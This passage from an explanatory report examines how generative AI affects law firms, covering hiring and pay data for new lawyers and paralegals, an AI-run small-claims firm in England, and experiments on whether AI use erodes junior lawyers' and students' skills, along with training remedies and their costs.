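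Firms with lower fees may have more reason to adopt AI, since they compete for work that clients can easily move to another firm. Zhang and colleagues compared survey ratings of how well 41 large firms had integrated AI with the firms' revenues. The top-rated group averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, and the lowest-rated group averaged $1.61 million. A rich firm can still be slow to adopt AI, perhaps because its clients forbid it on their most important matters.

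### New lawyers, paralegals and job cuts

American law graduates still find work easily. *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026), written for NALP, an association of legal careers professionals, reports that 92.8% of the class had a job ten months after graduating, the second-highest rate on record. A record 84.6% had jobs that required a licence to practise law.

Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 of these graduates, about 540 fewer than the year before. This was the first fall since 2014. The graduating class was also 7% smaller, so the share hired by these firms barely changed, from 18.3% to 18.2%.

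Large firms recruit mainly through summer programmes for students, so the size of those programmes is a better guide to their hiring plans. Participation has fallen sharply for two years, and Gray and Taylor expect the class of 2026 to get fewer jobs at large firms. Gray asks whether generative AI is partly responsible or whether firms are correcting for the hiring boom after the pandemic. It is not possible to tell from these figures, and a correction alone could explain a fall of this size.

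NALP's *Strong Entry-Level Legal Employment Persists Despite Sharp Drop in Federal Government* (2026) puts the median starting salary in private practice at $155,000, down 3.1%. NALP attributes the fall to mergers and a change in which firms hired graduates, not to salary cuts. The median in the largest firms was $225,000. The median for all graduates rose 18%, from $85,000 for the class of 2022 to $100,000 for the class of 2025, well ahead of inflation.

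The number of paralegals relative to lawyers changed little between 2022 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2024 there were about 376,000 paralegals and 865,000 lawyers, or 43.5 paralegals for every 100 lawyers, compared with 43 in 2022. Over those two years, median pay rose by about 11% for lawyers, 7% for all workers and 3% for paralegals. So far, this contradicts the prediction that lawyers' pay would not outpace the typical worker's. The fall in paralegals' relative pay may be a sign of deskilling, but it happened when few firms made much use of AI.

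Law firms that blame AI for job cuts may have other reasons as well. In November 2025, Clifford Chance, one of London's largest firms, planned to cut about a tenth of its London business-services staff, who are support staff rather than lawyers. It cited AI, but also lower demand for some services and the transfer of work to countries such as Poland and India. Moving work to cheaper places saves money in the way Babbage described.

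### A law firm run on AI

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide its service through AI. The firm uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. It began with small, similar cases, as the banking record would suggest.

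The regulator licensed it as a law firm, not as a new kind of business. Named solicitors remain responsible for what the software produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The software needs the client's approval before each step, and it may not suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.

Because of the rules on who may own a law firm, an American company would find this harder to copy outside Arizona and Utah.

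### Whether juniors still learn judgement

British banks lost a way of training lenders when they stopped letting branch staff practise on small loans. Law firms may be about to lose one too. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline describes three ways in which juniors learn from work that AI can now do. Drafting forty motions teaches them things that reading forty good ones does not. Following citations from case to case shows them how the decisions fit together. Seeing a motion fail when they expected it to succeed teaches them how confident to be.

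Cline argues that lawyers learn to spot a missing authority by having missed some themselves, so checking AI's work is not an easy substitute for doing it. The problem may not show up in the trials. If AI helps the weakest people most, a junior who has learned little can produce acceptable work for years, until the tool fails or the junior has to train someone else.

This argument does not rest on data, and there is a good reply to it. Lorie Almon, who chairs the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, points out in Runyon (2026), *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, that the profession has never established which parts of an apprenticeship teach judgement. Some of the work may have made money without teaching it. Large firms gave much of their document review to contract lawyers years ago, and nobody has shown that the firms' associates became worse lawyers as a result.

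### Errors and lasting skill loss

Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports that law professors at Illinois found students who used chatbots more prone to critical errors. The professors warned that AI could cause widespread deskilling, especially among inexperienced lawyers. But errors made while using AI show only that the students relied on it too much, not that they lost an ability they once had. Experience does not always prevent such errors either. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a federal prosecutor with a 30-year career reportedly resigned in 2026 after using AI to catch up on a filing.

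To detect skill loss, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. Four professors at the University of Minnesota did this in 2026 with about 100 law students. The students first had 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources, and half of them could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then worked without AI, answering six questions without their notes and writing a memo that applied the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

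The professors had expected the students who began with AI to understand the law less well, but this did not happen. Those students' summaries were 50% to 70% better, and their memos on the client's problem were better too. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* takes this as a sign that early access to AI strengthened the students' own reasoning. A simpler explanation is that students could consult their earlier summary while writing the memo, and those who had used AI had a better summary. The closed-book questions are a fairer test of what the students had learned, and the AI group did no worse on them.

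Weak memos tended to improve in the last stage, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Students with good drafts seem to have accepted changes they should have rejected, as people on a short deadline might.

Other experiments disagree with each other. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko contrasts the Minnesota result with a Cornell study in which students who had used AI on one task did worse on later ones and gave up sooner. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and that the gain was still there a week later. Those who had asked AI to explain concepts improved more in their unaided essays.

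All of these experiments covered a few hours' use, but skill loss would take months or years. Some longer evidence comes from people at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. The 90-day trial with patent lawyers also found a gain in unaided work, but only among experienced lawyers.

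The colonoscopy study found the opposite. After AI became routine, doctors detected fewer growths in procedures done without it. Critics doubt that the fall was real, and even if it was, it may be temporary. The study did not test whether detection rates recovered after a period without AI. Spotting a growth depends heavily on attention, and doctors used to software pointing growths out may have been looking less carefully.

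The difference between the lawyers and the doctors may also come from how they used the tools. A lawyer who edits an AI draft still has to think about the same legal questions and sees another way of answering them. Software that marks a growth on the screen gives the doctor less to learn from. If that is right, AI that explains its reasoning and shows its sources should do less harm to skills than AI that only gives answers.

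### What schools and firms are trying

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. Cline cites research showing that how well pilots fly manually depends on how recently they have flown by hand, not on their total hours. This suggests the skill fades without practice but pilots can maintain it. American regulators have told airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually, but the legal profession has no similar rule.

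Law schools have begun to restrict AI in early training. The University of Texas changed its policy in 2026 to prevent skill loss. Runyon describes proposals for students to learn legal reasoning without AI, then use AI for research while checking everything it produces, and only later build it into their work. Other programs rely on practical experience. Northeastern University's law students spend almost a year in full-time jobs before they graduate. New Hampshire lets some students qualify through supervised work instead of the usual two-day bar exam.

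The law firm Fredrikson & Byron trains associates to supervise and check AI's work, and now recruits for curiosity over familiarity with particular tools. Some firms are interested in simulated cases, where AI can give juniors feedback much more often than a partner could. The argument for these remedies rests mostly on experience in other professions, such as medical residency, and it will take years to see whether they produce better lawyers.

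Having associates practice drafting without AI also costs firms money. Suppose an associate has drafting work that would take 600 hours a year by hand and 300 with AI. Doing a fifth of it by hand would take 120 hours instead of 60. If clients will not pay for the extra 60 hours, and the firm could otherwise have billed that time at $600 an hour, the firm loses $36,000 a year per associate. Thomson Reuters expects AI to save lawyers five hours a week, or about 240 hours over a working year, so the extra 60 hours would use up about a quarter of the time saved.

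A firm that pays to train associates may not benefit, because they can leave for a competitor. Under hourly billing, clients used to pay unintentionally for much of junior lawyers' training. Many already refuse to, and firms now have to decide whether to pay for it themselves.
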